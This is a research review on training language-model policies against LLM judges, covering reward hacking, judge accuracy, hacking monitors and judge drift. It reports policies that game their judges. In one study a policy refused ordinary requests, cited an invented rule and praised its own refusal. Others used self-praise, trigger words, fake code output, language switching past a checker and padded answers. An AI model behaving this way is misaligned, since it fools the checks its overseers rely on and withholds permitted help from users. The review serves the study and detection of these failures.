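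Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the initial rise and add a limit that Gao and colleagues had not pinned down. They treat true quality as normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and prove that with *M* comparisons to learn from and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the expected gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

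where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While *K* is the smaller of the two terms, the ceiling rises with the square root of the KL divergence, which matches the early part of the 2022 curves. Past that point, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about which outputs are good. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this data limit by only 37%.

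They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer Qwen3 proxies. The best gold reward grew in line with the square root of log *M*, although plain log *M* fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. *M* has no direct counterpart for a prompted judge, because a prompted judge has no comparison dataset. The closest equivalent is probably the information already in the judge model and its prompt about how to tell good outputs from bad ones.

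### Why accuracy at the top decides the result

Validation gives every ordinary output the same weight, but training gives most of the weight to the few that score highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how lopsided this is. They rank the starting policy's outputs by true quality from 0 to 1, so an output at 0.8 is better than 80% of the others. The judge may put them in a different order. Let *g*(*u*) be the true rank of the output that the judge ranks at *u*. If training maximizes the judge's score minus *β* times the KL divergence (a different *β* from the one above), the best possible policy makes each output more or less likely in proportion to *e*<sup>*u*/*β*</sup>. Its win rate, the chance that one of its outputs beats one from the starting policy, is

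$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

At *β* = 0.1, outputs that the judge places in the top tenth make up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and those in the bottom half less than 1%.

Compare two flawed judges. One ranks everything correctly except that it reverses the order within the best half of the outputs. The other reverses the order within the worst half. If people check the judges on random pairs of ordinary outputs, both agree with them 75% of the time. Putting the two judges into the formula gives these win rates:

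| KL divergence | Perfect judge | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.65 nats | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 1.30 nats | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.91 nats | 98% | 98% | 52% |

The judge that mixes up the bad outputs is almost as useful as a perfect one. With the other judge, the win rate rises a little and then falls back towards 50%, even though the two judges would have scored the same in validation on ordinary pairs.

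The theory assumes that the judge's score depends only on an output's true quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. This rules out a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers, a kind of preference that a policy might learn to exploit. The theory's emphasis on the top-scoring outputs probably still holds, because such a preference does its damage by lifting bad outputs into the top group.

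There is some direct evidence that judges are less reliable on high-quality responses. *Chasing the Tail* had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then checked how often the rubric scores favoured the same response as GPT-4.1 did when it compared two responses directly. The two methods agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The study counted ties as disagreements, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Ties still hurt training, as they did with true-or-false verdicts.

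The same problem occurs outside language models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a prediction model whose average error is small but whose top recommendation has none of the predicted benefit, because the option that looks best lies in a region where the model had little data.

A random validation sample of 200 outputs contains only about ten from the top 5% of the judge's scores, which is too few to estimate the judge's accuracy on such outputs well. After training, the policy may write mostly outputs that score this high, or higher than any in the sample.

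### Passing bad outputs and failing good ones

In the rare-flaw example, the judge passes bad outputs. Suppose instead that it always fails one kind of good output, again 0.5% of the total. Validation agreement is the same 89.6%. After one round of training, though, the policy no longer produces that kind of output, and agreement has *risen* to 90%. Losing those good outputs is a drawback, but training doesn't reward the policy for producing outputs that the judge wrongly fails.

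The asymmetry also appears when a team samples until an output passes. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time. Judge A passes no wrong answers but only 45% of right ones. With up to 50 attempts, the team gets a right answer 99% of the time. Judge B passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Judge B is more accurate on the policy's outputs, at 94% against 89%, but the team gets a right answer at most 82% of the time, however many attempts it allows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general result that, with many attempts, wrongly passed answers limit how often the team gets a right one. If returning a wrong answer is also worse than returning none, the best number of attempts can be small. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found it was three or fewer for Llama 3.1 8B on a coding test, even when computation was free.

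In training, the claim depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed errors that strike at random, whatever the output looks like. In their simplest model, the share of bad outputs *p* changes over time according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2,\qquad J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *s* the standard deviation of the rewards. If *J* is positive, bad outputs die out eventually, and errors only slow this down. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a *J* of 0.6, so it would still train a good policy if its mistakes were random. Both kinds of mistake lower *J* equally. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, wrongly passing was slightly worse. With *J* at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong passes and 16.0 when most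 were wrong fails, against 20.8 with correct rewards.

Patterned errors have very different effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on long sums with decimals, using a program that checked answers against the correct ones but had errors added on purpose. In one run, the program failed every answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, but the models found ways around the rule and kept learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

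When the program instead passed any answer containing a certain word, the models learned to include that word. When the word was "Certainly", they added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, but they stopped improving too early. When it was "python", OLMo learned to write what looked like code followed by an invented result. OLMo's final accuracy was 0.6% with "python", 64.3% with "Certainly" and 85.6% with correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

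The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range, leaving only answers on one side of the right one. This lowered the initial error rate but made the result worse, apparently because it pushed the model to guess consistently high or low. How often the trigger appeared at first mattered more than the error rate, as did whether outputs containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Rare triggers that came with bad outputs usually faded, so the 0.5% flaw in the example above would not necessarily take over.

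Naturally occurring wrong passes do not always become more common during training, either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied coding tests that let some incorrect programs through. Training rewards were inflated, but Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out tests did not suffer and wrong passes did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy seems not to have learned to produce them systematically.

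Passing bad outputs is more dangerous than rejecting good ones mainly when the policy can learn to produce bad outputs that pass. Language-model judges seem vulnerable to this. Their specificity, the share of bad outputs they reject, tends to fall as policies get stronger, and Gupta and Joshi's survey found that they wrongly accept outputs more often than they wrongly reject them.

Wrongly failing good outputs also harms training. In one experiment covered by the survey, correcting a maths checker's wrong fails raised the trained policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. If a judge fails every answer in some subject, the answers all get the same score, so the policy learns nothing about that subject.

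## What happened to tested judges during training

Training a policy against a judge that did well in validation can still make the policy worse. In 2026, three research groups trained policies against judges whose accuracy or flaws they already knew, then compared the judges' scores with those of a *reference judge*, a more trusted judge or panel whose scores stand in for true quality. All three studies used language models as the reference, so a reported drop in quality means that those models rated the policy's outputs lower. People checked the reference ratings only in part.

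### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. "Non-reasoning" judges learned to output a score directly, while "reasoning" judges learned to write out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning (distillation), then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

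The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same response, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average squared difference when their scores are paired at random. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

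Liu and colleagues then trained three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps on instructions the judges had not seen. The reference judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts at intervals during training, but gave no rewards.

| Judge used in training | Alpha with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
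| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.88 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.85 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.86 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge. The scores they received from the reference judge improved for a while and then dropped. This happened with judges of every size, though larger ones delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy did not prevent the drop.

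Alpha didn't predict which judges would fail. The judge with the highest alpha in the table led to reward hacking, and the two 4B reasoning judges had opposite results although their alphas differed by less than 0.01. Agreement does seem to matter somewhat, though. Policies trained with an 8B judge distilled from very short reasoning, which had an alpha of 0.80, showed more severe reward hacking than those trained with a similar judge with an alpha of 0.86. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it.

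The last two rows of the table show high reference-judge scores for policies trained with reasoning judges, but at least one of those policies had stopped doing the tasks. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained on the 4B distilled judge and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. The reference judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulation, and rewriting the prompt to target this exact pattern didn't help.

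The trick also worked on another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, the Llama policy won 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 won 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 won 92.4%. The Llama policy won only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies did not match its results. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy against a judge that compares pairs of responses, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. One of its methods was to invent extra requirements that its own response met.

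The distilled judges had learned to reason like the reference judge, so they probably also picked up its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses in a small distilled judge could then exploit them in the large reference judge. The judges trained without distillation had different weaknesses, and exploiting those did not work on the reference judge. If this explanation is right, a reference judge closely related to the training judge is a poor safeguard, because a policy can raise both judges' scores by exploiting the weaknesses they share.

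The judges used for training were fine-tuned, which limits how far the study's results apply to judges that are only prompted. But gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 were ordinary prompted judges, and a much weaker policy fooled them both without being trained on rewards from either.

### How much of the new credit is wrong

A policy trained on a flawed judge usually improves in some ways and exploits the judge in others. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish real improvement from exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in two runs and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in two others. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics and judge prompt.

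Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria, gave credit the panel denied on 10.3%, and denied credit the panel gave on 6.8%.

During training, they checked 300 test prompts every 25 steps. A credit is *new* if the judge now says the response meets a criterion but did not say so at the previous check. It is *wrong* if all three panel judges reject it. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the weight of criterion *i*, let *N<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if its credit is new, and let *X<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Then

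$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_iN_iX_i}{\sum_i w_iN_i}$$

If a policy gains new credits with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 2, the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%. This measure is cautious because a credit that only two of the three panel judges reject doesn't count as wrong.

| Run | Judge's agreement before training | Exploitation rate |
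|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge with 82.9% agreement can still start with an exploitation rate of 39%, because agreement counts all verdicts, and most of the easy ones may be criteria that the response plainly fails. Suppose the panel finds that the responses meet 30% of the criteria. The judge's correct credits then make up 30 − 6.8 = 23.2% of all verdicts and its wrong credits 10.3%, so 31% of the credit it gives is already wrong.

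The rate can also rise without the judge getting worse at any particular kind of response, as in the earlier example of a rare flaw. Once the policy runs out of easy improvements, more of the new credit comes from the judge's mistakes. That fits what happened with GPT-4o-mini, whose scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off.

The kinds of mistakes the judges made hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the response hadn't said, and in 29.4%, it accepted something merely related to what the criterion asked for. The proportions were similar for both judges, although gpt-oss-120b made about a seventh as many mistakes. Reading the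 validation errors carefully could therefore have revealed how the judge would fail, although the agreement rate couldn't be used to predict how often.

Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the idea that quality fell. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. GPT-4.1 did the grading, so these scores also depend on a model's judgment. Exploitation also increased in larger policies. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

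Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 human verdicts in each field. They report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a grader's performance on "pass" and "fail" verdicts, however common each is. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the panel is more reliable than that judge. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel members' range. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree, which makes gpt-oss-120b's exploitation rate of 15–28% hard to interpret. Also, the experts graded responses from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, whose outputs may be harder for the panel to judge.

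Each setup had only one training run, and chance can make a large difference. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical maths runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how much the policy's normal responses differ from those it writes when given the rubric.

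The calculation has three steps. First, the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. Second, the same policy computes how likely it was to write each of those responses, once with the rubric and once without it. Both figures are average log-probabilities per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Third, the gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

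If a response has an average log-probability of −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.5. If training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −1.0, the gap narrows to −0.2. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much as it would with the rubric, even when it can't see it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's scores always peaked at or near the end, so they provided no reason to stop earlier. With the weak medical judge, the gap and the panel's scores both peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy and at step 200 for the 14B policy. For the 32B policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's scores at step 400.

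The gap could narrow misleadingly if the responses written with the rubric got worse during training. The researchers ruled this out for the two runs with GPT-4o-mini. The panel scored responses written with the medical rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, including those from the untrained policy.

The signal may be useful to a team that trains its own policy and can read its log-probabilities, but so far the evidence comes from one family of policies. The signal also depends on a good rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the gap kept narrowing to the end, which would suggest that training was going well, but other judgments of the same run suggest that it wasn't.

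### Correct verdicts on incomplete criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy from that run with the starting policy. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged without them.

The models also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. By the end, responses were 2.8 times as long as at the start.

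The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Over training, the share of the first kind of criterion that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while they did slightly worse on the second kind. Listing the facts a good answer needs is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or padded. A policy can then score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong.

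This failure differs from the judge misreading a response, because a judge could apply such a rubric perfectly and still train a worse policy. Comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people using the same rubric would not reveal the problem. The stronger judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality for medicine, but the policy from every run still lost to its starting point when the panel judged without rubrics. The science policy trained on gpt-oss-120b came closest, winning 37.6% of the time.

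The result has two weaknesses. The evidence that the rubrics caused the decline is only correlational, because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. The comparison without rubrics also wasn't neutral about length. In its prompt, the researchers asked the models to rate conciseness and told them to score a long response with several errors below a short, accurate one. Many people would agree with that instruction, but no human raters compared the two policies.

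### Which weaknesses a policy finds

Every judge has flaws, and a policy exploits only some of them. To study which ones and when, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known flaws to a judge on purpose. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$\text{reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b$$

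The clean score comes from a judge using the normal rubric. A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B. Since the system records the clean score separately, the researchers could see when the reward and the clean score began to diverge. But the clean judge also has flaws, so its score only approximates true quality.

They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on medical questions, with four biases for each: a preference for particular words, a particular layout, phrases that offer blessings, or self-praise. The *onset* of hacking is the first step where the average gap between reward and clean score has passed a threshold and the preferred feature appears in a large enough share of the highest-scoring outputs. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common answer.

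| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instruction following | Blessings | – | Never |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
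| Medical | Layout | – | Never |

*Discoverability* is how soon the policy starts to exploit a bias. Wang and colleagues relate it to the odds ratio in the table, which they measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did the task well. Such a feature spreads early because training on good responses also reinforces it. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so the policy took much longer to start using it. Within each task, the order in which the policy began to exploit the biases matches the order of their odds ratios. This held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, though they tested only three biases per task. They suspect the policy rarely produced the feature to begin with in the two settings without hacking.

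*Exploitability* is how fast hacking grows after onset. In most runs, the feature became much more common within 100 steps. The exception was the layout feature in the instruction-following task. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. The layout seems to have been hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

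Self-praise took hold late, around step 460, but did the most damage. Training on the clean score alone raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy ended at 43.2 with the blessings bias, 44.4 with the particular-words bias, and 36.1 with self-praise, well below where it started. A team that checks for hacking only in the first few hundred steps could miss self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking by comparing outputs from different points in training, without access to the clean scores. The better version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each sampled step in isolation, missed three of the six. The evaluation included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

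Real judges can have several flaws that are hard to separate. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined flaws that existing judges already had. The judges decided whether a policy's answer to a maths problem matched the correct one, and most of them sometimes passed worthless answers, such as a lone symbol or a stock opening phrase. The study used a program to determine which answers were actually correct, and its results matched a hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

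Their prediction is simple. A flaw can spread only if the policy produces the worthless answer *and* the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. With 256 responses per training step,

$$\text{exposure}=256\times\text{rate produced}\times\text{rate accepted}$$

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers follow one worthless pattern, and the judge accepts 60% of those answers. The pattern's exposure is 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time, which gives it an exposure of 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

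In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited a pattern, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. Acceptance rate alone would have predicted that first pattern in 6 of the 12. However, exposure predicts only the first pattern, and in several runs the policy later moved to one that the judge accepted more often.

Accuracy was again a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit a judge. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it was fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Fine-tuning had improved the judge on ordinary answers but made it much more likely to accept two of the worthless patterns.

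Hacking occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and scales each reward by how unusual it is. If only one response passes, it gets a boost of 2.47; if six pass, each gets 0.54. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only one that passes, and would then get the larger boost.

In these experiments, the original policy produced the worthless patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and runs without intervention showed no hacking within 300 steps. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy on data that included the patterns. Because of this, the results are better evidence of which flaw a policy will exploit first than of how often hacking occurs in normal training.

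### Optimizing a prompt instead of the policy's weights

A system can learn to score well with a judge even if nobody changes the model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes AI agents that review contracts for a business. A language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt and kept the versions that scored better. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanation of a problem with a human reviewer's.

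The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at identifying contract problems, measured against human reviewers' decisions, didn't change.

This is one case from a field report with single-run figures and small test sets, but it's still useful because people labeled the contract problems. It also shows that a team can't assume its judge is safe from optimization just because the team uses a commercial model it cannot train. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that prompts have an advantage over weights because people can read them. A reviewer might well have noticed that the prompt required a passage of jargon, but the effects of a subtler change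 would be harder to foresee.

Gains from prompt optimization can hold up when other judges grade the results. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide its search for better prompts and to score the results. The researchers then had judges from other model families grade the same outputs from ten of its prompts and ten from a competing method. Its prompts scored higher with Llama 3.3 (4.68 to 4.50) and with every other judge. The lead therefore probably didn't come only from a quirk of Llama 3.3, but different judges can share a weakness, as GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

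### Training runs that people checked

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, is the classic experiment with human raters. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, optimized summarization models against it to different degrees, and asked people to judge the results. People liked the summaries more after a little optimization but less after a lot, while the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. Later studies that used models as the standard of truth found the same rise and fall, although this experiment tested a trained reward model rather than a prompted judge.

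A more recent study with human evaluation was a clear success. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model served as the judge and graded each plan against a rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric items.

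So a judge no stronger than the starting policy can still produce gains that people recognize. The rubric probably made this possible, since it gave the judge information from the paper that the policy didn't have. In early experiments the plans had become much longer, an obvious form of hacking, so the researchers set a strict length limit and penalized plans that broke it. Because the experts judged only the finished model, the study doesn't show whether the judge's agreement with them changed during training, or whether more training would have made the plans worse.

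*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also checked a judge's scores on outputs from trained policies. Its three authors rated how harmful 150 responses from 11 models were, without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 and 0.81, respectively). But it rated responses in two of the three test environments as less harmful than the authors did, so they relied on it to measure changes in harmfulness over training, not absolute levels.

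That is encouraging, but this judge only evaluated the policies. A different judge supplied the training rewards, so training did not directly reward the policies for exploiting this judge's mistakes. The authors also chose responses with a wide range of judge scores, which makes high agreement easier to achieve.

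## What changes when the judge model or its prompt is replaced

Replacing the judge model or editing its prompt can change the grades a team gets for the same outputs. This is called *judge drift*, and it can happen without new users or training. Because the outputs and their human labels stay the same, any change in agreement between the judge and the labels comes from the judge.

### The same outputs under a new judge

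The simplest change is a uniform shift. Suppose a new judge scores every output one point lower on a scale from 0 to 10. A team that re-grades all its policies with the new judge will rank them as before, but a chart of scores over time will show a drop on the day of the switch.

Replacing the judge model or its prompt can change verdicts even if every score shifts by the same amount, because the pass mark stays fixed. Suppose outputs pass at 7 or above, and the new judge scores each one a point lower. If 20 of 100 outputs used to score exactly 7, all 20 now fail. If none had scored 7, no verdicts would change.

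The new judge may also weigh qualities differently, which can change rankings. For example, suppose policy A writes thorough answers and policy B writes brief ones, and the old judge gave them average scores of 7.5 and 7.0. The new judge gives more weight to brevity and scores them 7.0 and 7.4. The average over both policies falls only from 7.25 to 7.2, but B now ranks above A.

In the middle of a training run, the effect depends on how the method uses the rewards. A common approach is to sample several responses to one prompt and standardize each reward *R* within that group:

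$$\text{standardized reward}=\frac{R-\text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If the new judge only shifts or stretches the old judge's scores *R* uniformly, to *aR* + *c* with *a* positive, the standardized rewards don't change as long as one judge grades the whole group. If the switch happens partway through a group, training reinforces whichever responses the more lenient judge happened to grade.

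Fixed penalties and thresholds elsewhere in the pipeline can also become unsuitable for the new judge's scores. Suppose a run subtracts 2 marks from overlong answers, and the old judge scores a good overlong answer 4 marks above a mediocre short one. The good answer still wins by 2 marks. If the new judge scores them only 2 marks apart, the penalty makes them tie. LLM-jp-4 requires the best score in a helpfulness pair to be above 6, so a judge one mark stricter would turn scores of 7 and 5 into 6 and 4, and the pair would be dropped from the dataset. These effects follow from the arithmetic, not from an experiment on switching judges during a run.

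### Steady averages, different verdicts

The average score is a poor check on a new judge. Suppose two judges grade the same 100 outputs:

| | New judge: pass | New judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge: pass | 45 | 15 |
| Old judge: fail | 16 | 24 |

The pass rate goes from 60% to 61%, but 31 of the 100 verdicts have changed, 16 from fail to pass and 15 from pass to fail. The pass rate reflects only the net change of one verdict. If the judge decides which outputs reach users, 15 outputs that used to reach them no longer do, and 16 that used to be blocked now do.

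*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured both quantities on real judges to test a method for monitoring them. Gemini 3.1 Pro first scored about 1,500 chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and about 1,500 summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In one test, Li then replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a separate test, Li kept the original model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. The shifts below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and "same score" is the share of items whose score did not change.

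| Criterion | New model: shift | New model: same score | Stricter prompt: shift | Stricter prompt: same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | | | | |
| Helpfulness | +0.064 | 63.6% | −0.152 | 45.0% |
| Correctness | −0.008 | 70.0% | −0.120 | 55.1% |
| Coherence | +0.022 | 82.5% | −0.092 | 62.9% |
| Complexity | +0.050 | 72.5% | −0.043 | 77.5% |
| Verbosity | +0.072 | 62.6% | +0.025 | 71.0% |
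| **Summaries** | | | | |
| Overall | +0.048 | 69.7% | −0.230 | 26.2% |
| Accuracy | +0.031 | 84.4% | −0.097 | 65.7% |
| Coverage | +0.071 | 65.6% | −0.193 | 31.9% |
| Coherence | +0.037 | 78.6% | −0.134 | 51.0% |

The average correctness score changed by only 0.008 under the new model, about 0.03 of a point on HelpSteer2's original scale from 0 to 4, yet 30% of the answers got a different score. Most of those changes were probably small, since the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.86, but a one-point change can flip a verdict near the pass mark.

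The correlations also help distinguish a shift in scores from a change in ranking. Under the stricter prompt, only 45% of helpfulness scores stayed the same, but the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.90. The judge had mostly scored everything lower, and a lower pass mark could undo much of that. For verbosity, replacing the model left 62.6% of scores unchanged, but the correlation was only 0.46. The two models seem to rank answers differently on that criterion, and changing the pass mark won't fix that.

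The change of model was larger than Li's term for it, a "silent version bump", suggests. The judge was switched from Google's Pro tier to its Flash tier, and the paper's appendix describes the new judge as a smaller model. The numbers are therefore a better guide to a planned move to a cheaper judge than to a provider's minor update. They compare the judges with each other, so they don't show which was closer to human labels.

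In most cases, the stricter prompt changed scores more than the new model did, unsurprisingly, since it was meant to make the judge stricter. Prompt edits that shouldn't change scores are a harder test.

### Small edits to the judge prompt

Zhu (2026), in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, reports an extreme case in which ChatGPT graded the same eight saved outputs under three versions of a judge prompt. The average scores were 0.0, 8.0 and 10.0 out of 10. Under the original version, the judge failed all eight outputs for lacking a required structure, and under the later two it failed none. Eight outputs are far too few to show how often this happens, but the case illustrates that a judge prompt is fragile when failing one criterion can reduce the whole score to zero.

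Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a much more careful test in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Their judges read a record of what an AI agent did, along with written safety rules, and answered "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers reworded the rules by altering the sentence structure, swapping in synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same.

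Judges sometimes change their verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed, so the study also ran each original prompt three times. It then calculated

$$\text{excess flips}=\text{flips after rewording}-\text{flips on a rerun}$$

As a comparison, the researchers replaced a strict version of the rules with a deliberately lenient one.

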